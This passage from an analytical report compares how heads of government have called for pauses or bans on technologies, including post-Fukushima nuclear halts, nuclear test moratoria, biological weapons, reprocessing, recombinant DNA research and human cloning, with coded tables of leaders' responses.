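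Schneider divides the competing explanations into immediate and background ones. The immediate ones include media coverage, which was far heavier in Germany than elsewhere, and the election due on 27 March in Baden-Württemberg, a state with nuclear plants that Merkel's party had governed for decades. The party lost, and the Greens took the premiership. One detailed study that Schneider cites concludes that removing nuclear power from the political agenda was an important goal in itself. The background explanations are the Green Party, the growth of the renewable energy industry and long-standing distrust of nuclear power. The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal* traces the anti-nuclear movement to the early 1970s and describes protests by hundreds of thousands of people well before the Chernobyl accident of 1986.

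Schneider's study combines a case history with an analysis of the network of organisations involved in energy and climate policy. It concludes that both the background and the circumstances of the moment were decisive. That is plausible, but Germany alone can't show which factor mattered more, because all of them were present there at once.

In *The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies*, Bernardi, Morales and colleagues (2018) compared 12 established democracies from March 2011 to March 2013, using news agency reports, opinion surveys, laws, parliamentary records and newspaper editorials. They suggest that an accident is more likely to change policy when opponents of the technology mobilise intensely, the public already agrees with them, and major political allies back them. They also suggest that such mobilisation is more likely where opponents can draw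 on an existing debate and organisations. They offer these as hypotheses for later research. Because the hypotheses came from these 12 countries, the same countries can't be used to test them.

The policy record fits them reasonably well. The NEA found that countries committed to nuclear power remained so, and that those with phase-out plans sped them up. Germany and Belgium both had such plans before the accident, and Italians had already voted against nuclear power in 1987. The World Energy Council saw no significant retreat from nuclear power outside Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Japan.

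China doesn't fit this pattern. It had no Green Party, no approaching election and the world's largest construction programme, yet its government halted approvals within five days. The most likely reason is that the halt disrupted little, since reactors supplied under 2 per cent of Chinese electricity in 2010 and the order left all of them running. There may therefore be two kinds of halt with different causes. A nervous government is enough for a short precautionary pause on future projects, whereas closing working reactors for good seems to need an organised opposition ready to use the opportunity. This is a guess based on few cases, but it is more useful than "accidents cause halts", which is false for most of the 29.

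### Before and after Fukushima

The other nuclear cases can't supply a rate, because no comparable list of exposed leaders goes with them. They do show how loosely a leader's call and a national halt are connected. (Halts to plutonium reprocessing are a separate matter, since they arose mostly from the fear of weapons.)

Austria halted nuclear power against its leader's wishes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky wanted to open the finished plant at Zwentendorf and put the question to a referendum in November 1978. Voters rejected the plant by about one percentage point, and parliament then outlawed nuclear power. The plant has never produced nuclear electricity. Kreisky still gets a 0 because he called for the plant to open.

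After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the Swedish parties agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power, and parliament stopped utilities from fuelling new reactors until it was over. Before the vote in March 1980, Prime Minister Thorbjörn Fälldin campaigned for building no more reactors and closing the existing ones within ten years, which is a clear 3. His side narrowly lost, and parliament settled on a slower phase-out, to end by 2010. In 2010 Sweden still had ten reactors, and parliament voted to allow replacements.

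Felipe González's government in Spain halted work on five reactors in 1984, mainly because the utilities had borrowed heavily to meet a demand for electricity that never appeared. The Basque separatist group ETA had also attacked one of the sites and murdered two of its chief engineers. A decade later, a new law made the halt permanent. The order scores a 4, but forecasters can learn little from it about how leaders respond to a frightening technology.

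After Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident in history, fewer leaders called for a halt to nuclear power than one might expect. The Dutch government shelved its plans for new reactors. Italy stopped after the 1987 referendum, so voters led the decision there. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, kept the country's reactors running and created an environment ministry. The accident's effect on countries without nuclear plants lasted longer than any moratorium. By 2010, only China, Mexico and Romania had connected a first nuclear plant since the accident, according to the IAEA.

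South Korean president Moon Jae-in is the clearest example of a leader who ordered a halt without a new accident. In June 2017, at the ceremony to close the country's oldest reactor, Moon announced that South Korea would drop its plans for new reactors and not extend the lives of old ones. He had promised this in his election campaign, after forged safety documents and a power failure that staff concealed had damaged trust in the industry over several years. The government suspended work on two partly built reactors for about three months while a panel of citizens studied whether to finish them. The panel voted to finish them, and Moon accepted the result.

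### How long the halts lasted

Most of these halts outlasted the leaders in office at the time, but a few were short. Wen ended his suspension in 2012, and Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, reversed the Korean policy in 2022. In Japan, a new government brought nuclear power back into the national energy plan in 2014, and the first reactors under the new safety rules restarted in 2015. Tokyo Electric Power, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted one of its reactors in January 2026. The Hamaoka plant, which Kan asked to close, has stayed shut.

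Several governments moved to reverse nuclear bans or phase-outs in the mid-2020s, when they were worried about gas supplies and carbon emissions. The Belgian parliament repealed its phase-out law in May 2025. Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill that year to let Italy build reactors again. Swiss voters banned new reactors in 2017, but the Federal Council has wanted to lift the ban since 2024. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Chancellor Merz has called Germany's nuclear exit a mistake but has also said it is too late to undo.

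A government can also cancel its nuclear plans without any leader calling for a halt. Vietnam's government kept its plans for reactors after Fukushima, then cancelled them in November 2016 because coal had become cheaper and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. It revived the project in 2024. A researcher who looked only at outcomes might easily mistake the cancellation for a delayed reaction to the accident.

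### The count

| Leader | Date | Grade | Trigger event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operators, March to June 2011** | | | | |
| Merkel, Germany | 14–15 March | 4 | Fukushima | Became a ban; last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Wen, China | 16 March | 4 | Fukushima | Approvals resumed after 19 months |
| Kan, Japan | 6 May | 3 | Fukushima | One plant, still shut; national policy reversed in 2014 |
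| Leuthard, Switzerland | 14 March | 4 (minister) | Fukushima | Ban on new reactors in 2017; government wants to lift it |
| Sarkozy, Obama, Cameron, Medvedev, Singh, Lee | March | 1 (refused a halt) | Fukushima | Programmes continued |
| **Planners, March to June 2011** | | | | |
| Berlusconi, Italy | March | 4 | Fukushima | Referendum ended the plan; new bill in 2025 |
| Chávez, Venezuela | Mid-March | 4 | Fukushima | No plant |
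| Netanyahu, Israel | 17 March | 3 (doubtful) | Fukushima | No plant |
| Abhisit, Thailand | Spring | 2 | Fukushima | Postponed again in 2012 |
| **Other years** | | | | |
| Kreisky, Austria | 1978 | 0 | None | Voters stopped the plant; ban still in force |
| Fälldin, Sweden | 1980 | 3 | Three Mile Island | Slower phase-out, abandoned in 2010 |
| González, Spain | 1984 | 4 | Debt and overcapacity | Permanent from 1994 |
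| Moon, South Korea | 2017 | 4 | None; election promise | Reversed in 2022 |

Among the operators, the strict count is 3 in 29, or 10 per cent, and the broad count is 4 in 29, or 14 per cent. Leaving out Kan, whose request concerned a single plant, lowers the strict count to 2 in 29, or 7 per cent. Counting the Swiss Federal Council as a head of government would raise the strict count from 3 to 4 in 29.

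If all four countries were among the agency's 34 planners, the strict count is 3 in 34 (9 per cent) and the broad count is 4 in 34 (12 per cent). Without Netanyahu, the strict count is 2 in 34 (6 per cent). Among all 65 interested countries, the strict count, including Netanyahu, is 3 in 65 (5 per cent).

These fractions are more likely to be too low than too high. For the 19 operating countries with no 2011 entry in the table, the evidence is that their governments announced no comparable halt in those months. A review of policies would probably miss a prime minister who called for a halt but didn't get one. The range around 3 in 29 is also wide, and all seven of the strict and broad calls from leaders other than Kan came within about seven weeks of a single accident.

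## Nuclear tests and other military technologies: pauses between rivals

When Merkel shut seven reactors in 2011, Germany lost some electricity, but no foreign power gained an advantage. A leader who halts weapons tests takes a bigger risk, because a rival that keeps testing may end up with better weapons. Even so, leaders of seven of the nine countries that now have nuclear weapons have at some point ordered a halt to nuclear tests. Most of these halts came when the risk was lower, because the country had just finished a round of tests or its main rival was stopping too.

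### Nehru's standstill

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. The fallout contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making others seriously ill. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told parliament that such tests should stop. He proposed a "standstill agreement" on the explosions, even if ending the production and stockpiling of the bombs had to wait. India sent the speech to the United Nations, which reprinted it in the *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954).

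Nehru asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing and to publish what they knew about the bomb's effects. He also wanted countries without the bomb to join the appeal. He proposed no inspections, and India's covering letter treated the standstill as separate from the UN's long argument about inspections. The speech is a clear 3, though India gave up little by making the proposal because it had no bomb to test.

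Neither power stopped testing. The commission referred disarmament to a sub-committee of five countries, after voting 10 to 1 against a Soviet amendment that would have added India, China and Czechoslovakia. In February 1955 a British MP asked the government to support suspending tests during the disarmament talks. According to Hansard (1955), Winston Churchill replied that he would certainly not associate himself with such a decision at that time. Another MP, John Strachey, crediting the physicist Robert Oppenheimer with the phrase, answered that a halt would be "self-policing" because scientists could detect a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. Governments disputed that claim for the next forty years.

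### The pause of 1958

Nikita Khrushchev became Soviet premier in late March 1958, and the Soviet Union halted all its nuclear tests on 31 March. Khrushchev (1958) explained the terms to China's premier in *Letter from Nikita Khrushchev to Zhou Enlai*. He had asked the United States and Britain, the only other nuclear powers, to stop as well, and the Soviet Union would no longer consider itself bound if they didn't. He argued that three countries could reach an agreement fairly easily, but that more countries might have the bomb if they waited. Earlier Soviet proposals had included international supervision, but this halt had none.

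It also came at a convenient time, when the Soviet Union had just finished an exceptionally intense series of tests and the United States was about to begin its own. Dwight Eisenhower pointed this out in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958). He complained that Moscow had promised in bold headlines not to test again, then added in small type that it might. But he also suggested that technicians from both sides study what controls a halt would need.

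Experts from eight countries did so in Geneva that summer and agreed that supervision was technically possible. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, issued on 22 August, Eisenhower (1958) offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would then extend the halt a year at a time if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. Harold Macmillan's government in Britain made a similar offer the same day.

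The offer was partly a matter of public relations. In *Telegram Secto 8 From John Foster Dulles at USUN*, Secretary of State Dulles had advised that a halt limited to weapons tests would still allow peaceful explosions "without loss of world propaganda effect".

A Soviet diplomat, Arkadev (1958), sent Khrushchev's answer to the United Nations in *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev said a one-year suspension was meaningless because preparing the next series of tests took a year anyway. He counted over thirty American explosions between 28 April and 26 July, accused the West of using the Soviet halt to gain a military advantage, and declared that the Soviet Union was no longer bound by it.

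The Soviet Union resumed testing in the autumn, saying that American tests had released it from its promise to stop. It continued briefly even after negotiations had opened on 31 October and the Americans and British had stopped. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that the Soviet tests freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would continue its suspension for the time being. The Soviet tests then stopped, and the first joint pause began.

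### How the pause ended

The negotiators never agreed on an inspection system, mainly because they disagreed about how well instruments could detect underground explosions. In August 1959 the Soviet government promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to NZ Press Association's *Atom Tests*. Four months later Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to test from the new year, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to pause testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, but the other three powers still did not test.

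On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. A week later the United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961) attributed the decision to military needs, especially work on missile defences, and to the Berlin crisis. Soviet workers had been preparing the test sites for many months, and the board thought the leadership had probably made the decision in late July. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American tests to resume, in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961).

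People who argue that a pause favours whichever rival secretly prepares to end it usually cite this case. The argument is good, but it leaves out that Eisenhower had already let the American commitment expire. The Soviet Union broke no agreement, though it did break its own 1959 promise, unless French tests count as Western ones.

Kennedy tried again with a narrower halt in a speech in June 1963. He said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't, and that it would not be the first to resume. Monitoring stations abroad could detect atmospheric tests fairly well, so he needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. On 25 July, negotiators initialled a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground. The next day, Khrushchev praised Kennedy's speech in a conversation with an American envoy, according to a U.S. State Department *Editorial Note*.

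### Gorbachev's nineteen months

Both countries kept testing underground for the next two decades. On 29 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and asked the United States to stop on the same day. The Soviet halt would last until 1 January 1986, and longer if the United States refrained from testing. The Soviet mission circulated his statement at the UN in Safronchuk's *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1985).

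Gorbachev was general secretary of the Communist Party at the time, not premier. The strict count includes him because he plainly ran the country, but a coder who goes by formal office would leave him out.

Ronald Reagan refused. His officials cited the Soviet Union's resumption of testing in 1961 and said the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an explosion in Nevada, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that his government would not link inspections to a moratorium. The American tests continued. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said it was free to test too, according to the Associated Press' *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. It did not test, however, and in August Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of the year.

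Some verification existed by then, although neither government ran it. An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), had agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations around each country's main test site. By November, American scientists were operating instruments at three places near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The planned permanent stations would detect explosions there as small as the equivalent of a few tons of conventional explosive. The US government would not let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada locations unless they also watched an American test and a demonstration of an American measuring device. The House of Representatives voted to withhold funding for a year from all but the smallest tests, then dropped the plan in negotiations with the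 Senate.

In a secret memorandum, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), senior Soviet officials wrote that the halt had been politically valuable, but that the United States had tested 23 times during it and more restraint might harm Soviet security. They proposed resuming tests only after the first American test of 1987, and keeping the number of tests near its old level so as not to lose the goodwill the halt had earned. They recommended announcing the decision late in the week, when Western media gave world events the most coverage.

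The government followed this plan closely, announcing the decision on 18 December. The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union followed on 26 February, after ordering the American scientists to switch off their equipment, as NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported. Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* reported that Gorbachev called the suspension a success because it had shown that a total ban was possible and that inspectors could check it. He may have been sincere, but a leader can also benefit from calling for a pause that the other side is sure to refuse.

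### The halts that lasted

On 5 October 1991 Gorbachev announced another moratorium on nuclear tests, to start immediately and last one year, and asked the other nuclear powers to follow, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. He was responding to deep cuts in nuclear forces that George H. W. Bush had announced a week earlier. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, calls Bush's method "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that each president acted alone and challenged the other to match him. Gorbachev gave up little on testing, since the Soviet Union had already stopped without declaring it. Boris Yeltsin kept the moratorium after the Soviet Union broke up, and Russia has announced no nuclear test since.

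France followed on 8 April 1992, suspending its nuclear tests until the end of the year. François Mitterrand made the decision and his new prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, announced it to parliament, according to *Les premières décisions françaises* (2026), an exhibition panel from France's atomic energy commission (CEA). Bérégovoy hoped the suspension would encourage the other powers. The Los Angeles Times' *France Suspends Nuclear Testing for Rest of the Year* (1992) described it as an attempt by the Socialists to attract environmentalist voters. In a written question to the Assemblée nationale, a deputy objected that the United States and China were still testing. Britain declined to follow, and a minister told parliament in June that it still needed a minimum programme of tests, according to Hansard (1992).

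In the United States, Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium in 1992 as part of a spending bill, which Bush signed in October while objecting to the testing clause. He gets a 0 because his signature is no evidence that he wanted the halt, although under the coding rules a leader's signature can turn a cabinet decision into an endorsement. Bill Clinton gets a 4 because on 3 July 1993 he extended the moratorium as long as no other country tested, and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. The next day Mitterrand and his conservative prime minister, Édouard Balladur, extended the French suspension indefinitely, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 1471*. China broke Clinton's condition by testing in October, but he kept the moratorium. Britain also had to stop because it tested in Nevada.

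The French halt depended on Mitterrand. By November 1993 his own defence minister was saying France needed more tests, as Down To Earth's *Fissures in France* (1993) reported. Jacques Chirac had opposed the suspension since at least 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995), and in June 1995, a month after becoming president, he announced that tests would resume. France carried out six and stopped for good in January 1996. China declared a moratorium that July, just after its last test. In September the UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions.

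India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and each announced a moratorium on testing within weeks. North Korea's Kim Jong Un announced a moratorium in April 2018, before meeting American and South Korean leaders. He said at the start of 2020 that he was no longer bound by it, but North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017.

### Trump's order to test

The 1996 test ban treaty has never come into force, although 179 countries have ratified it, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The world's largest nuclear powers have refrained from testing only because of separate promises, which define a nuclear test differently. The American moratorium covers any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Since 2019 Washington has accused Russia of breaking this standard and has raised similar concerns about China.

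On 29 October 2025 Donald Trump wrote that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The American Institute of Physics noted that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a torpedo, but those tests were of delivery systems and did not explode warheads. Vladimir Putin asked officials whether Russia should begin preparing for nuclear tests, and said it would test if another country did. China urged the United States to keep its moratorium.

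Thirteen months later, the order had apparently not led to a nuclear explosion. *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (Arms Control Association, 2025) estimated that the United States would need at least 36 months to resume contained tests. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to a kind of test that China allegedly conducts in secret. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in October the Trump administration was seeking reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China. On 20 November, *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start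 Testing Nuclear* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Luckey, a weapons entrepreneur, was still urging the government to start nuclear testing.

Specialists interviewed by Losey (2025) for the Defense News article *Experts* agreed that if the United States tested, other countries would too, and would use the chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than a thousand tests, so it loses less from a halt than a country that has carried out fewer. This helps explain why the moratorium has lasted so long, and suggests that the country in the lead may be more willing to pause than the one behind.

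### Plutonium, germs and satellites

The other military cases are fewer, and their grades rest on the general historical record.

Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for a Soviet promise. He ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence. His advisers saw little use for such weapons in a country with nuclear ones. He also supported a British plan for an international ban, which became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a huge programme that Boris Yeltsin acknowledged twenty years later. The United States still kept to its renunciation, presumably because it had hardly wanted the weapons.

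Reprocessing used reactor fuel extracts plutonium, which can go into new fuel or bombs. In 1974, India exploded a device made with such plutonium. On 28 October 1976, five days before a presidential election, Gerald Ford deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and asked all countries not to export the technology for at least three years. Jimmy Carter, who beat him, deferred American commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977. Carter didn't insist that allies stop, and France, Britain and Japan carried on. Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but by then American companies saw no profit in reprocessing.

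In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. On 18 April 2022 the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and asked other countries to make the same commitment. Her announcement belongs in the broad count because she wasn't head of government. More than thirty other countries, almost none of which had ever had such a missile, have since made the commitment. Russia, China and India, which had all destroyed satellites in tests, did not join them.

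### Who asks, and on what terms

Calling for a halt is much easier for a leader whose own country has nothing to stop. In August 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico and Sweden, along with the former president of Tanzania, jointly appealed for an end to nuclear tests. The five sitting heads of government score a 3. India is a partial exception among them because it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974, though it had no arsenal. Many other leaders of countries without nuclear weapons made similar appeals during the Cold War, but there is no way to calculate a rate for them without a full list. On frontier AI, most prime ministers, like Nehru, would mainly be asking other countries to stop, while the American and Chinese leaders, like Eisenhower and Khrushchev, would have to stop work in their own.

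Leaders of nuclear-armed states nearly always attached conditions to a pause in testing, but often did not enforce them. Eisenhower in November 1958, Gorbachev in April 1986 and Clinton in October 1993 could each have resumed testing under the terms they had set, but all three continued the pause. The conditions seem to have mattered mostly in domestic politics, where they let a leader say that the country was still free to test.

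Verification mattered less to the test pauses than leaders suggested in their speeches. None of the pauses, including Eisenhower's, began with an agreed inspection system in place. Governments relied on their own instruments, and Reagan's still refused to stop testing after Moscow allowed American seismologists near its main test site. The pauses ended in 1961 because of Berlin and missile defence, in 1987 because the United States refused to stop testing, and in 1995 because of a French election. None ended because inspectors caught a government cheating. Verification may still have been essential for a permanent treaty, which would have been much harder to leave.

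### Counting the military cases

| Leader | Date | Grade | Trigger event | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear tests, states with the bomb** | | | | |
| Khrushchev, Soviet Union | March 1958 | 4 | None; fear of fallout | Resumed that autumn; joint pause from November to 1961 |
| Eisenhower, United States | August 1958 | 4 (conditional) | Geneva experts' report | Resumed in 1961 |
| Macmillan, Britain | August 1958 | 4 (conditional) | Geneva experts' report | Resumed in 1962 |
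| Kennedy, United States | June 1963 | 4 (atmosphere only, conditional) | None | Treaty within two months |
| Gorbachev, Soviet Union | July 1985 | 4 (party leader) | None; Hiroshima anniversary | Resumed in February 1987 |
| Reagan, United States | 1985–86 | 0 (refused) | Gorbachev's request | Tests continued |
| Gorbachev, Soviet Union | October 1991 | 4 | Bush's arms cuts | Russia kept the halt |
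| Mitterrand, France | April 1992 | 4 | None; green vote | Chirac resumed in 1995 |
| Bush, United States | October 1992 | 0 (objected) | Vote in Congress | Tests stopped anyway |
| Clinton, United States | July 1993 | 4 (conditional) | End of Congress's nine months | No test since, despite Trump's order |
| Chinese government | July 1996 | 4 (no named leader) | End of its own tests | Officially still in force |
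| Vajpayee, India | May 1998 | 4 | End of its own tests | Still in force |
| Sharif, Pakistan | June 1998 | 4 | End of its own tests | Still in force |
| Kim, North Korea | April 2018 | 4 | Summit diplomacy | Disowned in 2020; no test since 2017 |
| **Nuclear tests, states without an arsenal** | | | | |
| Nehru, India | April 1954 | 3 | Bravo fallout | No halt |
| Alfonsín, Papandreou, Gandhi, de la Madrid, Carlsson | August 1986 | 3 (one joint text) | None | No American halt |
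| **Other technologies** | | | | |
| Nixon, biological weapons | November 1969 | 4 (ban) | None; policy review | Treaty in 1972; Soviet Union cheated |
| Ford, reprocessing | October 1976 | 4 | India's 1974 explosion | Carter extended it |
| Carter, reprocessing | April 1977 | 4 | India's 1974 explosion | Reagan lifted it in 1981 |
| Harris, anti-satellite tests | April 2022 | 4 (vice-president) | Russian test | Rivals did not join |

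The strict count for test halts is 7 of the 9 nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia (including the Soviet Union), Britain, France, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The broad count adds China, for 8 of 9. The remaining state, Israel, has never acknowledged a test. These fractions cover about seventy years, so they aren't comparable with the 3 in 29 for reactors, which covered less than four months. Of the fourteen people who have been American president since 1945, three (21 per cent) ordered a test halt. The counts exclude leaders who only sought a treaty. The most obvious addition would be Carter, who opened talks on a full test ban in 1977.

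Leaders in five of the nine states (the Soviet Union, France, the United States, Britain and India) kept to a testing halt while a rival was testing. The American, British and Indian leaders risked little. The Soviet Union tested for only a few days after the United States and Britain stopped in 1958, China was far behind the United States in 1993, and India had just tested five devices when Pakistan tested in response. Excluding these three states leaves 2 of 9, the Soviet Union and France.

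Another way to count is by how leaders responded to requests to stop testing. Khrushchev asked two leaders in 1958, and Gorbachev asked one in 1985 and the leaders of the four other declared nuclear powers in 1991. Three of the seven (Eisenhower, Macmillan and Mitterrand) ordered a halt within a year of being asked. None did so immediately, and two attached conditions.

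## Cloning, gene editing and dangerous pathogens

Biologists have asked for pauses, mostly on work in their own field, but heads of government have rarely joined them. Human cloning is the exception, and the first leader to act on it did so before the main scientific bodies had made any request.

### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join genes from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University had combined DNA from a monkey virus with genes from a gut bacterium. The virus carried tumour genes, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that they might get into bacteria that live in people, so Berg put off further work. On 26 July 1974 he and other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to defer certain experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them.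 The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in science. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists wanted the work to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the vast majority of the work, issued such rules in summer 1976, setting a level of containment for each kind of experiment. At the highest level, researchers worked behind airlocks in protective clothing and showered on the way out. For some experiments they also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

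In Britain, Ashby (1974), the chairman of an official working party, wrote to Berg that its members thought the pause "has been valuable" because it had made researchers assess the situation. The working party then recommended that the research continue under rigorous safeguards. The education and science secretary, Fred Mulley, accepted this in August 1975, but asked researchers "not to proceed with work already identified as involving potentially serious hazard" until he had further advice (Hansard, 1975). Mulley's request scores a 3 and goes in the broad count, because he was a minister. Historians don't seem to quote anything similar from the prime minister, Harold Wilson.

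The closest a leader came to endorsing a pause was two years after the letter, when Ford (1976) wrote in *Memorandum for the Heads of Departments and Agencies* that the NIH guidelines "extend a moratorium that the scientists themselves imposed" and prohibit certain types of experiments. Since the NIH paid for nearly all the work and Ford publicly defended its rules, he would score a 4 under the coding rules. But the guidelines had let most of the research restart, and Ford asked his departments only to cooperate with the health secretary, who was setting up a committee to review federal policy. His score is therefore a doubtful 4, and the counts below show the result with and without him.

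Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits congratulated Ford's administration on the guidelines but pointed out that they bound only researchers with federal funding, according to a staff memorandum attached to Connor's *Guidelines for Conducting Genetic Research* (1976). Ford replied that he shared the concern and left it to the committee. Bill Clinton and Donald Trump later faced the same limitation.

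Leaders may have stayed out in 1974 because they weren't needed. Berg's group had addressed its letter to scientists, who complied. Richard Nixon was also occupied with Watergate, and he resigned two weeks after the letter appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, argued that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the alarm about their own work, and that the scientists settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. He doubted that the same method would work for embryo research or genetically modified crops, where commercial interests and moral convictions divide people.

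### Clinton and the sheep

In late February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, producing Dolly. On 24 February Clinton asked his bioethics commission to report on cloning within 90 days, according to Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on Human Cloning Legislation* (1998). The Minnesota Daily reported that he decided not to wait for the commission's findings after learning that researchers in Oregon had cloned two monkeys from embryos.

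On 4 March 1997, President Clinton barred every federal agency from supporting human cloning (Clinton, 1997, *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings*). He explained in a written directive that the existing limits on embryo research did not cover all agencies. Because private money paid for much of the work in this area, he also asked companies, universities and foundations for "a voluntary moratorium on the cloning of human beings" until the commission and the country had debated it. The request scores a 3 and counts as a pause because it included a condition for ending.

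The halt required almost no sacrifice. When a reporter asked how much federal money was going into human cloning, Clinton said that as far as he knew there was none. His staff had already called people in the biotechnology industry, who seemed glad to take part. Three weeks later the industry's trade association, BIO, confirmed its support in a letter, *Support of Voluntary Moratorium* (1997).

The commission reported in June 1997 that trying to clone a human being was unacceptably dangerous to the child. Clinton then sent Congress a bill to stop anyone, public or private, from creating a child this way (Clinton 1997, *Remarks Announcing Proposed Human Cloning Prohibition Legislation*). The bill would still have let scientists clone animals and human cells. Clinton called it a ban, but it gave Congress a chance to reconsider after five years, so a coder could reasonably record it as a long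 pause. He hoped that other countries would do the same. Congress did not pass the bill, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person. In January 1998, after the Chicago physicist Richard Seed announced that he would open a cloning clinic, Clinton again asked Congress to act. These statements count as one case.

### How to count a communiqué

Jacques Chirac went further than Clinton. On 29 April 1997 he said he would use the June summit in Denver to ask the other large industrial countries to ban human cloning (Los Angeles Times, *France's Chirac to Seek Ban on Human Cloning*, 1997). He said that cloning people was already illegal in France and that the main problem was "outlawing it around the world". The same day, the German Research Association asked Helmut Kohl's government to seek a worldwide ban and argued that a moratorium would not be enough.

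On 22 June 1997, the G8 leaders adopted the text Chirac had sought. In paragraph 47 of the *Denver Summit of the Eight, Final Communique* (1997), they agreed that each country should act domestically, and that all should cooperate closely, to prohibit the creation of a child by "somatic cell nuclear transfer". This technique, which the Scottish scientists used to make Dolly, involves putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg.

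A summary from the G8 Centre called this a moratorium, while the Center for Genetics and Society's *Other International Bodies and Cloning* (2006) called it a worldwide ban. The leaders used the word "prohibit" and gave no end date or condition, so the coding rules make it a ban. All eight leaders adopted it in person, and each gets a 3. Chirac is slightly harder to code because by the summit he had lost a parliamentary election and was sharing power with a Socialist prime minister, Lionel Jospin. If the Denver text were the only evidence, it would be doubtful whether he counted as a head of government, but he had already made his own call in April, before the election.

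In October 1997, European leaders meeting at the Council of Europe in Strasbourg pledged to outlaw any intervention to create a human being identical to another, "whether living or dead", according to Down To Earth's *Ban on human cloning* (1997). The Council had 40 member countries, five of which were also in the G8. If every member sent its head of government, 43 leaders across the two groups called for a ban on human cloning that year, more than in the nuclear and military tables combined. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because some members will have sent a president who doesn't govern.

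Counting each joint text once reduces the 43 leaders to four occasions (Clinton in March, Chirac in April, Denver and Strasbourg). These make up a single episode, because all four responded to the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and Chirac had announced in April what he would ask for in Denver.

Every G8 country except the United States now has a law against cloning a person. Russia's law, passed in 2002, began as a five-year moratorium.

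### Bush, embryos and the United Nations

In 1998 American scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Extracting them usually destroys the embryo. The grades for the rest of the cloning episode are based on the general historical record.

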